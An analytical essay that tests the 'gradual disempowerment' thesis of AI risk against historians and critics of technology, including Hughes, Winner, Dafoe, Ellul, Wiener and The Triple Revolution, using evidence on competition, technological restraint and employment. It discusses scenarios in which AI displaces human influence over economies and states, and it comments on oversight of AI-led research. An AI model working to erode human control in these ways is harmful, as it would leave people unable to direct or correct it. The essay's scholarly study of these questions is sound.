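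Hughes argued that a system gains momentum as it grows, because it acquires factories, investors, trained staff and laws that depend on it continuing in the same direction. The German chemical company BASF began making ammonia at very high pressure in 1913, at first for fertiliser, and greatly expanded production during the First World War to supply explosives. After the war, its expensive equipment and skilled engineers had too little to do, so it used them to make wood alcohol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than petrol made from imported oil. In 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, agreed to supply it to the new Nazi government, which wanted fuel that an enemy could not cut off.

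Hughes's idea of technological momentum resembles Collingridge's point that a technology is easy to change only while it is young. Hughes put more weight on the money and careers already committed to a technology than on people's ignorance of its effects. He didn't think momentum was irresistible, and the history of London's electricity supply supports him. In 1926 Parliament created a board to build a national grid with a single frequency, and the city's many separate suppliers gradually gave way. The same events also give determinism slight support, because Britain ended up with much the same kind of system as other countries.

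Winner criticized the constructivists, the followers of Pinch and Bijker, in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He admired their precise case studies but complained that they explained how a technology arose and largely ignored its effects on people's lives. In his view, they also overlooked the people left out of disputes over a technology, seldom looked for economic patterns that recur across disputes, and wouldn't say whether the outcome was good.

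Winner could have used the air tyre as an example. The groups in Pinch and Bijker's account are mainly European makers and riders. But the tyre created a huge demand for rubber in the 1890s, and agents of King Leopold II of Belgium forced people in the Congo to collect it. A great many of them died. The Congolese had no influence on the tyre's design, so a researcher who looks only for groups that shaped the design will miss the people the tyre harmed most.

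Constructivists did widen their studies. In 1996 Ronald Kline and Pinch described American farmers who at first hated the car, then jacked up their Model T Fords and used the rear wheels to drive washing machines and saws. This shows that users can give a machine purposes its maker never planned. It answers only part of Winner's complaint, because the farmers could adapt the car but had little say over whether the countryside would come to depend on it.

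Winner's point about excluded people also limits the constructivist objection to gradual disempowerment. Pinch and Bijker explain a technology by the groups that can influence it, and so far those groups have all been made up of people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that most people will stop belonging to any group with influence. People's long record of shaping technology can't rule that out if they had this influence because makers needed their money and work.

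### Dafoe's two scales

Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015), published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, tried to show where each side is right. Dafoe reviewed 60 works, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals of the field, and found that scholars used the phrase mostly to dismiss other people's claims. The sample covers only this field's use of the term, so it would miss an economist who defended the same idea under another name. Dafoe proposed a more useful meaning, in which a claim is more determinist the more it stresses technology's independence and its power to shape society.

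He argued that both sides can be right at different scales. A historian who follows a few engineers for five years will see accidents, quarrels and compromises, while one who compares whole countries over two centuries will see that nearly all of them built railways and power stations. For example, London and Chicago differed greatly in 1913, but both had electricity.

Scale alone doesn't explain why local differences should fade, since they might just as well grow. Dafoe therefore offered a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism. It works roughly like this:

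1. States, firms and other groups use different technologies and organise themselves in different ways.
2. Some of these combinations produce more wealth or military strength than others.
3. Groups with weaker combinations lose wars, customers or territory, or copy the stronger ones to avoid this.
4. The stronger combinations spread, along with any features that people dislike.
5. Over a large area and a long time, only a narrow range of combinations survives, whatever each group would have preferred.

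Japan's history with guns fits these steps well. Portuguese traders introduced them in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. After the Tokugawa family unified the country around 1600, the government restricted gunmaking, and for two centuries hardly anyone fought with guns, though historians dispute how far guns disappeared. Japan had no rival at home or nearby to punish the decision. In 1853 American warships arrived with a demand that the country open its ports, and by the 1870s Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles.

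Dafoe regarded this mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which technologies vary and something in their surroundings selects among them. In Japan the selection pressure came from foreign warships. For the bicycle it came from customers and race officials, so constructivist accounts fit the broader theory too. The two kinds of case differ in how much freedom people have to change the selection criteria.

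*Technological Change and the International System* gives some statistical support for the role of competition. It finds that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, and argues that governments encourage adoption when they fear attack or coercion. This favours an explanation based on selection over Ellul's self-augmenting technique, which doesn't depend on rivals. But faster adoption doesn't show that people were made to accept technologies they disliked.

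### Competition and the form of states

In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Dafoe, Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel later examined how the same competitive pressure, together with technology, shapes the internal structure of states. "Anarchy" here means only that no higher authority protects states from one another.

Napoleon destroyed Prussia's army in 1806, and the next year the king issued an edict abolishing serfdom, partly because his ministers thought free peasants would farm and fight better. Competition benefited ordinary Prussians in this case. If it did so because armies needed willing soldiers, then a technology that replaces soldiers could remove the benefit, even in countries whose rulers wanted to keep it.

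Spruyt (1994) argued in *Institutional selection in international relations* that sovereign states had advantages over other ways of organising territory. They standardised weights and measures, for example, and as their economies became more orderly they could fight wars more effectively. That supports the idea of selection between forms of government. But *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* finds that competition doesn't always favour the same form. Competition produces large, decentralised empires in what the paper calls low-density systems and large, centralised states in high-density ones.

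That work also questions a mechanism associated with Tilly, whose history Kulveit and colleagues used as the basis for their account of the state. In Tilly's account, war makes rulers need more resources, so they extract more from their people. In the newer account, rulers try to raise as much as they can whether or not a foreign enemy threatens them. If so, peace between the great powers would protect citizens less than one might hope, because even a ruler without rivals would have a motive to replace costly soldiers and clerks.

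### The objection applied to gradual disempowerment

In August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raised the constructivist objection against Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He also criticised Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms. He credits both with bringing economics, politics and culture into the discussion of AI risk, but thinks they remain largely determinist, because in their scenarios AI advances while society slides towards disaster without much opposition.

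One of Jedlička's complaints is that both scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each change makes the next one larger. He finds no counteracting feedback, in which a change provokes something that reduces it, as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets too warm. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether governments or public opinion might correct a failing economy, and argue that harmful influence would weaken them as well. He and they disagree about how strong the correction would be and how long it would last.

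A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. Suppose human influence starts at 100 points and AI takes away 5 points a year. People resist more as they lose more, but they also need influence to resist, so each year they win back 30 points times the share they have lost times the share they still have. Influence then falls to about 79 points and stays there, because people win back about 5 points a year at that level (30 × 0.21 × 0.79). If AI instead takes away 8 points a year, influence keeps falling, because people can win back at most 7.5. It takes roughly fifty years to fall from 70 points to 30, and the rest disappears within about a decade.

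The numbers are arbitrary, but the two outcomes correspond to the two positions. Jedlička would be right if resistance is strong compared with the pressure to adopt AI, and Kulveit and colleagues would be right if it isn't. In the bad case, the decline would look fairly stable for decades, so it would be hard to tell the cases apart in time.

Jedlička also criticises the lack of any serious account of conflict. He argues that people who lose from a new technology organise, citing the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He expects something similar with AI. Workers and companies that make their living from it could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who have lost jobs or freedom could form a movement against it. People attached to an AI companion might defend it,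 while others might resist a system that tells them how to live. He adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

His historical cases ended differently. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and textile machinery continued to spread. The Swing rioters were also punished harshly, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. The difference was probably partly economic. A cotton manufacturer who gave up his machines would have lost customers to competitors who kept theirs. A farmer who went back to threshing by hand lost much less, because this gave winter work to labourers, many of whom his parish would otherwise have had to support.

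More recently, American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI in scripts. The strike shows that organised workers can redirect a technology that their employers want. But it succeeded because the studios needed writers, so Kulveit and colleagues could cite it to illustrate the leverage that people stand to lose.

### Expectations as a cause

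A "technological singularity" is the point at which machines begin to improve so quickly that nobody can foresee the results. The "social singularity" in the title of Jedlička's paper is the point at which people's response to that prospect becomes powerful enough to redirect AI, possibly before the technological one occurs. A rumour that a bank will fail can ruin a sound bank, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a forecast of AI catastrophe might lead people to stop the research, and so prove false.

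Jedlička says that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out how people interpret AI. That is not quite right. In its example, translators disappear only because everyone expects AI to replace them, so the forecast makes itself true. He is right that a forecast could also defeat itself, as Merton thought Marx's had, but neither paper gives a way to tell beforehand which will happen. People are probably more likely to stop a forecast from coming true if it frightens them than if it only steers them away from a career.

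Technological determinism matters in practice even if it is false. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who doubted that technology drives history but thought it matters that influential people believe it does. Dotson (2015) likewise considers the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable an obstacle to controlling them democratically.

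A recent example of technological determinism is an essay by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. The company argues that people discover technologies rather than shape them, that nobody controls the direction of progress, and that full automation is both inevitable and desirable. In *Technocalvinism*, written for the Cosmos Institute, Drago replies that this is faith presented as a law of history. He accepts that technological forces are powerful but says that people have steered them before, and he offers renewable energy as a model for AI that keeps people involved. A company that sells automation profits if its customers think they have no choice. This is a reason to check Mechanize's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

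Those who warn about gradual disempowerment needn't accept determinism either. A comment in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a LessWrong page named after the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that complete technological determinism has a major hole because it denies agency. It concedes that humanity is currently poorly coordinated, but points out that this could change, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose among possible technologies.

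### When competition overrules choice

Jedlička expects AI to spread differently in the European Union and China than in the United States, because of the EU's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's hold on the economy. Early decisions can also have lasting effects. Parliament chose one railway gauge for Britain in 1846, and Britain still uses it.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that a country chooses freely only as long as its choice doesn't put it too far behind its rivals. The choice of railway gauge hardly affects a country's competitiveness, because trains run about as well on one gauge as on another, but keeping people in charge of an economy could put a country far behind.

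Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one insists that humans make the important decisions. If this lowers its growth from 3 per cent a year to 2 per cent, then after 30 years its economy is still 75 per cent as large as the other's. Many countries live securely beside neighbours with a bigger advantage than that. But if AI raises the other country's growth to 10 per cent while the cautious one stays at 2, the cautious economy ends up about a tenth as large. It could then survive only if its neighbour was friendly or it had strong allies. As AI becomes able to do more without people, the situation moves closer to the second case.

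Agreement among many states is also fragile. If 20 governments each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a limit, and each decided independently, the chance that all would keep to it would be about 12 per cent. Whether one defector ruins the agreement depends, again, on how much the defector gains.

This is the best reply to the constructivists because it accepts nearly everything they have found. It grants that engineers disagree, users find new uses and movements win concessions, but adds that competition later removes the results that put their adopters at too great a disadvantage. The reply holds only if restraint seriously disadvantages whoever practises it, which anyone can check. Where the disadvantage has been small, or people have made it small, choices should have lasted.

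### Technologies that people held back

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he writes that history offers a surprising number of them, including strategically promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. His survey had reached about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

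The analysis matters because a technology can fail for many reasons. Some historians say American drivers rejected early electric cars partly because they thought petrol cars were more manly. But the batteries were also heavy and gave a short range, and electric cars became serious competitors only after lithium-ion batteries improved. A list of abandoned technologies therefore proves little until someone has shown that they would have been profitable.

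The historical record can also mislead in the other direction, because it favors technologies that lasted. In *No True Scotland*, part of a series on whether technology could have developed differently, Maas repeats a warning from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century the Kushans built towers of 400 feet or more near what is now Peshawar, taller than almost anything in Rome, but they were made of wood and burned down completely. Abandoned technologies probably leave fewer traces than successful ones, so progress looks more orderly in hindsight than it was.

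Maas also objects to people who dismiss older societies as not truly technological. If "civilisation" is defined as a society with writing and monumental stone buildings, then finding these in every civilisation proves nothing. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant society without writing. Heilbroner had argued in his later work that technology follows a predictable path mainly under capitalism, where an "economic force field" directs it. The historian Peter Perdue replied that agrarian societies before capitalism were hardly static.

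Cases from the distant past are good evidence that more than one technology can meet a need. They are weaker evidence about whether a society can keep to its own path today, because many of these societies had few rivals close enough to threaten them. Maas notes, though, that some complex states fell to peoples who lacked their technology, so competition hasn't always favoured the more advanced side.

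Human cloning is the clearest modern case of restraint. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, succeeding once in 277 attempts. Many governments banned the cloning of people within a few years, and no one has shown that a cloned child has been born. Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018, so biology probably isn't the only obstacle. But hardly anyone would gain from ignoring these bans. A cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other, most failed attempts would end in miscarriage or death, and other treatments help most couples who can't conceive.

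Nuclear power is a more mixed case. Its share of the world's electricity reached more than 17 per cent in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 against starting a reactor their country had already built, and it never ran. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. These were political decisions made despite large investments, so a popular vote can stop a technology with a good deal of momentum. But American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas, import electricity, or later build wind farms. France kept its reactors, and China is building many more.

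Nuclear weapons are a much harder test of the reply from competition, because they bring an obvious military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built. Most countries that could have built a bomb decided not to, some because the United States promised to defend them, and nearly all have signed a treaty that opens their nuclear industries to inspection. Governments reduced what a country would lose by abstaining, but they never persuaded the strongest rivals to give up the weapons altogether.

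| Technology | Cost of holding back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Very low | Almost universal restraint since the 1990s |
| Nuclear power | Moderate, because other fuels could replace it | Some countries gave it up and others expanded it |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Low until foreign warships came | Restraint for about two centuries, then rapid adoption |
| Nuclear weapons | High, but lower for countries with a powerful ally | Nine countries have them, far fewer than expected |

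### Whether AI resembles them

AI is almost the opposite of human cloning in what it offers to whoever goes ahead with it. Companies can sell it within months, armies want it, and it has no obvious substitute, since it is meant to do what other tools can't. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months, while the restraint on cloning has lasted nearly thirty years. In this respect, AI looks more like guns after 1853.

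In other respects AI resembles nuclear technology. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city, so governments can find them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, which at least shows that a state can slow a rival's access. But anyone who obtains the file of a trained model can copy it, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips, so a limit based on chips would have to tighten every year.

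The comparison also depends on what people are trying to restrain. Stopping AI altogether would mean giving up a great deal, but keeping people involved in particular decisions, such as judging trials, approving wars or dismissing workers, might mean giving up little. Competition leaves people most free to choose between options that perform about equally well. Drago's model of renewable energy is strongest here. Governments that subsidised solar panels when they were expensive created a market in which manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and solar power now often costs less than coal.

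For that to work with AI, arrangements that keep people involved would have to become nearly as productive as those that don't. Chess shows that such arrangements can fall behind. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Millions of people still play and watch human chess, because federations forbid computer help during games and spectators want to see people play. A federation would gain nothing by allowing computer help, but exporters and armies have rivals who would gain by replacing people with AI.

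## What the older critics predicted and what happened

Ellul, Marcuse and Wiener each made a few forecasts definite enough to compare with what has happened since. Many of the older critics' claims can't be checked this way because no event would have contradicted them.

The most useful text is *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum by the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers, scientists and activists. It argued that automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, which is also the central economic argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

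| Claim | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All peoples adopt the same techniques | Ellul | Largely borne out |
| They come to share one civilisation | Ellul | Failed so far, at least for values |
| Technical progress never goes backwards | Ellul | Untestable |
| Propaganda disables people's judgement | Ellul | Failed in its strong form |
| Advanced societies absorb all effective opposition | Marcuse | Failed for reforms, untestable for deeper change |
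| Automation causes worse unemployment than the 1930s, within about twenty years | Wiener | Failed |
| Private firms almost stop creating jobs | *The Triple Revolution* | Failed |
| A growing number of people give up looking for work | *The Triple Revolution* | Borne out for men, but not overall |

### Ellul and the year 2000

Ellul wrote in *The Technological Society* that civilisations once took different paths, but that all peoples now follow the same road, though some are further along it. He was right about tools and methods. There are more mobile phone subscriptions than people, and ports on every continent handle containers of the same few sizes.

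Values have not converged in the same way. *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that the countries' answers had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression. These differences matter even between countries that use the same technology, because life in a country that allows gay marriage is very different from life in one that imprisons gay people. This counts against a reply Ellul could make, that values matter little once everyone works by the same methods.

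No event could contradict Ellul's law that technical progress is irreversible. For example, the area under organic farming has grown for decades even though organic farmers harvest about a fifth less per hectare than conventional ones, but Ellul could say that they are efficient by another measure, such as pesticide use.

Ellul also believed that modern propaganda suppresses people's critical judgment by arousing collective passions. Poland's communist government controlled schools and broadcasting for four decades, yet in the partly free elections of June 1989 the opposition won 99 of the 100 Senate seats and every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest. Persuasion is often weak in democracies too. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign advertising and contact had, on average, no effect on whom Americans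 voted for in general elections. Neither case rules out subtler influence, such as schooling that teaches people to admire efficiency, which Ellul also counted as propaganda.

Ellul closed the book with predictions for the year 2000 by American and Soviet scientists, which the French magazine *L'Express* had printed in 1960. The scientists expected routine trips to the moon, entirely synthetic food, a world population four times as large, and knowledge sent straight into the nervous system by electronic signals. Ellul ridiculed them for never asking what this was for or how society would get there. His scepticism was sound, since the population only doubled and nobody walked on the moon from 1973 to 2000.

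Ellul himself predicted that only a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship could bring about the scientists' world without disaster. No such dictatorship appeared, and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, counted 86 free countries in 2000, up from 44 in 1972. But the scientists' world didn't arrive either, so his prediction remains untested.

### Marcuse and the opposition

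Marcuse argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that advanced industrial society had absorbed the groups that might have changed it. The book came out just before a decade of protest. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that July and the Voting Rights Act a year later. On 22 April 1970 about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. Congress passed the Clean Air Act that year and, in 1972, the Clean Water Act over President Nixon's veto. American emissions of the six most common air pollutants have fallen by more than three quarters since 1970, while the economy has more than quadrupled.

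Marcuse said that his book would waver between thinking that society could prevent any fundamental change and thinking that some forces might break through. He placed his remaining hope in outcasts, such as persecuted minorities and the unemployed. This fits the civil rights movement fairly well, but the Earth Day crowds included many comfortable, educated people of the kind he thought prosperity had silenced.

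He could still say that none of this changed society fundamentally. In May 1968 millions of French workers went on strike and many occupied their factories, but most went back after winning higher wages, and the governing party won a landslide in June. This supports his account of unions that bargain for a larger share without challenging the system. But if he counts every successful reform as absorption, no reform could prove him wrong.

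### Wiener and the automatic factory

On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the United Automobile Workers, to warn him about automatic machinery. Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation* (2018) quotes a passage in which Wiener said he had refused to advise a company on the subject. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, but that a war could bring mass unemployment within two years if it made replacing workers urgent.

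Wiener made the forecast public in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He expected computers to run assembly lines and do most clerical work, since "the machine plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". He called the automatic machine the exact economic equivalent of slave labour and argued that anyone competing with it must accept a slave's conditions. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He was a little more hopeful in the revised edition, because managers at two meetings had taken the danger seriously.

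American unemployment reached about 25 per cent in 1933 but never rose much above 7 per cent in the 1960s, so Wiener was wrong about both how much unemployment there would be and when. The absence of the major war that he thought would speed up automation doesn't explain the error, because his estimate of ten to twenty years was for peacetime.

The predicted machines arrived roughly on time in a few places. A reader commenting on Language Log's *AI panics* (2016) points out that General Motors installed its first assembly-line robot in 1961. Yet American car makers employed more people in 1978 than in 1950. *AI panics* itself argues that Wiener badly underestimated how hard it would be to make machines recognise patterns and to control robots.

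*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an essay written for an AI safety project, attributes the mistake to economics. In its borrowed example, a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, the same workers can make 15 of each once some of them move from sausages to buns, so everyone eats more and nobody needs to lose a job. A commenter replied that the revolution Wiener feared, which would devalue the human brain, hadn't happened yet.

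Both points can be right. The workers in the example can find other work because people are still needed to make buns. If machines also made the buns, for less than a worker needs to live on, there would be more hot dogs but no jobs. Wiener's reasoning describes a possible economy, but he was wrong to think the machines of the 1960s would bring it about.

### The Triple Revolution

The committee sent its memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, congressional leaders and the Secretary of Labor on 22 March 1964, according to its covering letter. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student leader Tom Hayden. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for combining computers with self-regulating machines.

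The argument about cybernation has four steps:

1. Most people get their right to consume by holding a job.
2. Machines can produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.
3. People who lose their jobs can buy little, so firms produce less than they could and lay off more workers.
4. The link between jobs and incomes therefore holds back the economy, and society should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

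The signatories wanted public planning, new taxes, cheap housing, and 100,000 additional teachers trained each year, but they didn't want to slow automation. They thought people freed from dull work could become better citizens. Kulveit and colleagues start from much the same economics but are more pessimistic, because they doubt that a government would keep serving people whose work it didn't need. The memorandum hardly discusses this danger, although it warns that "an efficient and dehumanized community" might emerge by default.

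It also gave evidence that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year since 1960, and that a machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 through its own efforts. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent, and the signatories thought the true number of people without work was twice the official 4 million, because many had stopped looking. They expected productivity to rise faster and private firms to create no significant number of new jobs.

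Robert Theobald argued in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964) that cybernation was "something completely new" rather than a continuation of the previous 150 years. Another signatory, the economist Ben Seligman, doubted in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, that the recent tax cut could do much for miners, car workers and others whose skills nobody wanted any more, even if it added 30 billion dollars of demand.

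### The commission's answer

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in August 1964. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought its job was to dispel the fear of technological unemployment, and noted that only two of its 14 members were economists. One was Robert Solow, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on economic growth. Reuther, who had received Wiener's letter 15 years earlier, was also a member.

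The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (February 1966), rejected the view that abundance was about to make paid work obsolete. It summed up its reasons in the sentence "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment stays level when

growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours worked

The commission expected output per hour to rise by about 2.8 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.9 per cent, while working hours fell slowly. Output therefore had to grow by a little over 4 per cent a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year, and the commission blamed government for letting demand lag.

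The best evidence came from the economy while the commission was sitting. Unemployment fell from 5.1 per cent when Congress passed the law to 4.0 per cent when the report was finished. It fell most for those with the least schooling. In 1965 the rate dropped from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent for people with eight years of school or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent for college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue. Employers hire from the front, where the best-educated stand, and reach the back only when they need more people. This answers Seligman for unskilled workers as a whole, but not for every miner. Coal mining had lost 46 per cent of its jobs in seven years, and the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, admitted in his introduction to the report that the country had failed to cope with the results in Appalachia.

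Part of the boom came from the Vietnam War, so a signatory of the memorandum could argue that arms spending had hidden the problem. But unemployment was again 4 per cent in 2000, when defence spending had fallen to 3 per cent of the economy from about 9 per cent in 1968.

Despite their different diagnoses, both documents called for an income floor. The commission also wanted the government to employ people whom nobody else would hire. Reuther and two other union leaders complained that the report lacked urgency. The report covered only ten years, so it can't refute a claim about what machines might do by 2030.

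### Jobs and the labour share since 1966

Private firms added more than 9 million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent. Productivity growth slowed after 1973 instead of speeding up. The commission also got some things wrong. It projected 88.7 million jobs for 1975, assuming that governments would keep demand high and unemployment at 3 per cent. The actual number was about 86 million, and a recession had pushed unemployment to 8.5 per cent.

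The memorandum was partly right about people who give up looking for work. About 97 per cent of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1964, and about 89 per cent are today. But so many women took jobs that the share of all Americans in that age group who were employed rose from about two thirds to four fifths. The memorandum also said that the unemployment rate of black Americans couldn't be expected to drop substantially. The non-white rate fell from 9.8 per cent in 1964 to 6.4 per cent in 1969, but it was still twice the white rate.

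Labour's share of income held up for longer than either side's argument required. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for private business outside farming, it stayed above 60 per cent until the early 2000s. By 2025 it had fallen below 55 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues cite a steadier figure, from a series for the whole economy. Most of the fall came before 2015, so generative AI can't have caused it. Economists blame imports, a few very profitable firms, earlier automation and the way statisticians count the income of the self-employed.

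Americans also get more of their income without working for it, mainly because the population is older. Government payments, mostly pensions and health care, made up about 8 per cent of personal income in 1970 and 18 per cent in 2022. Retired people have kept their political influence, since they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. This counts against the idea that a group must work to have influence, though the state still depends on taxes from younger people who work.

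Conversely, people can lose influence while keeping their jobs. Nearly 30 per cent of American workers belonged to a union in 1964, and about 10 per cent do now. Large strikes have fallen from hundreds in a typical year of the 1960s to a few dozen a year now. Someone measuring human influence by employment would have missed this change.

### Whether AI is different

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI, unlike earlier machines, to replace thinking in general. They call this "worker-replacing technological change", a term from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Similar claims had appeared by the 1960s. Wiener also expected machines to take over at least low-level judgement, and the memorandum quoted the Secretary of Labor as saying that new machines had, on average, the skills of a high school graduate. Some programs of the time could prove theorems from school geometry, but none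 had the general ability of a high school graduate.

However, people now instruct the machines differently. Wiener thought corner garages were safe because their work was so varied that a computer would need a new program for almost every job. Programming was expensive, so only large businesses with repetitive work could afford it. A user can now describe a new task to a language model in ordinary words, so variety no longer protects office work. This changes much less for the garage, where someone still has to do the repairs by hand.

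Under the commission's equation, if AI raised output per hour by 10 per cent a year while the number of workers and their hours stayed the same, output would have to grow by 10 per cent a year to keep everyone employed. The commission noted that the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 per cent for long. But faster growth might not help workers. The commission assumed that firms must hire people to meet new demand for goods. If firms could use more computers instead, there would be few new jobs.

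### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau survey question. The survey counts a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as an insurer that lets AI decide claims, so it shows little about who makes decisions. Large companies have gone further. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. If most firms that use AI gain so little from it, competition can't yet be forcing many firms to replace people.

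The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records studied by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. In August 2025 they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to others. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts the gap at 19 per cent. Drago and Laine predicted that companies would stop hiring juniors first, and a gap like this is what that first stage would look like.

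Critics offer other explanations for the gap, such as excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations wasn't changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found almost no effect on pay or hours up to 2024. Both studies are older than the Stanford update, and the gap should have closed as conditions eased if a general cause such as interest rates explained it. Even if AI explains all of it, the gap affects a small group of workers who had little influence to begin with. It would matter more for influence if the same firms later lacked experienced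 people to check the machines' work.

AI companies' reports about their own research come closest to measuring who does the thinking. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it benefits from a high figure because it sells AI.

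The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Outside checks suggest that people remain the bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

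None of these figures measures control directly. A laboratory's managers could hand over most of the research and still choose the projects, just as a film director can decide what a film is about without operating a camera. They would lose that choice if they could no longer tell a good proposal from a bad one, or if rejecting one put them too far behind a rival. A laboratory could learn something about both risks by recording how often its staff overrule the AI's plans and how the rejected plans turn out when a separate team tries them.

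## Why writers on AI risk rarely cited the older critics

Recent writers on AI risk seldom mention the memorandum *The Triple Revolution*, although anyone who argues today that machines will replace workers could learn a good deal from its failed forecasts. They also seldom mention most of the critics who were asking, when it was written, whether anyone directed technology.

### Who appears in the reference lists

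The January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, cites about 70 works, including Dafoe's article on technological determinism, *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) by the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, and a book by the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. It does not cite Ellul, Winner, Mumford or Marcuse. It also omits Hardin, Olson and Ostrom, although its argument depends on the kind of trap they studied. It cites Alexander only for a 2016 essay about automated companies, not for *Meditations on Moloch*.

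The same seven names are also missing from the reference lists of Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

| Work | Older writers on technology cited | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | McLuhan | Economics, the history of states, cultural evolution |
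| Hendrycks | None of the critics | Evolutionary biology |
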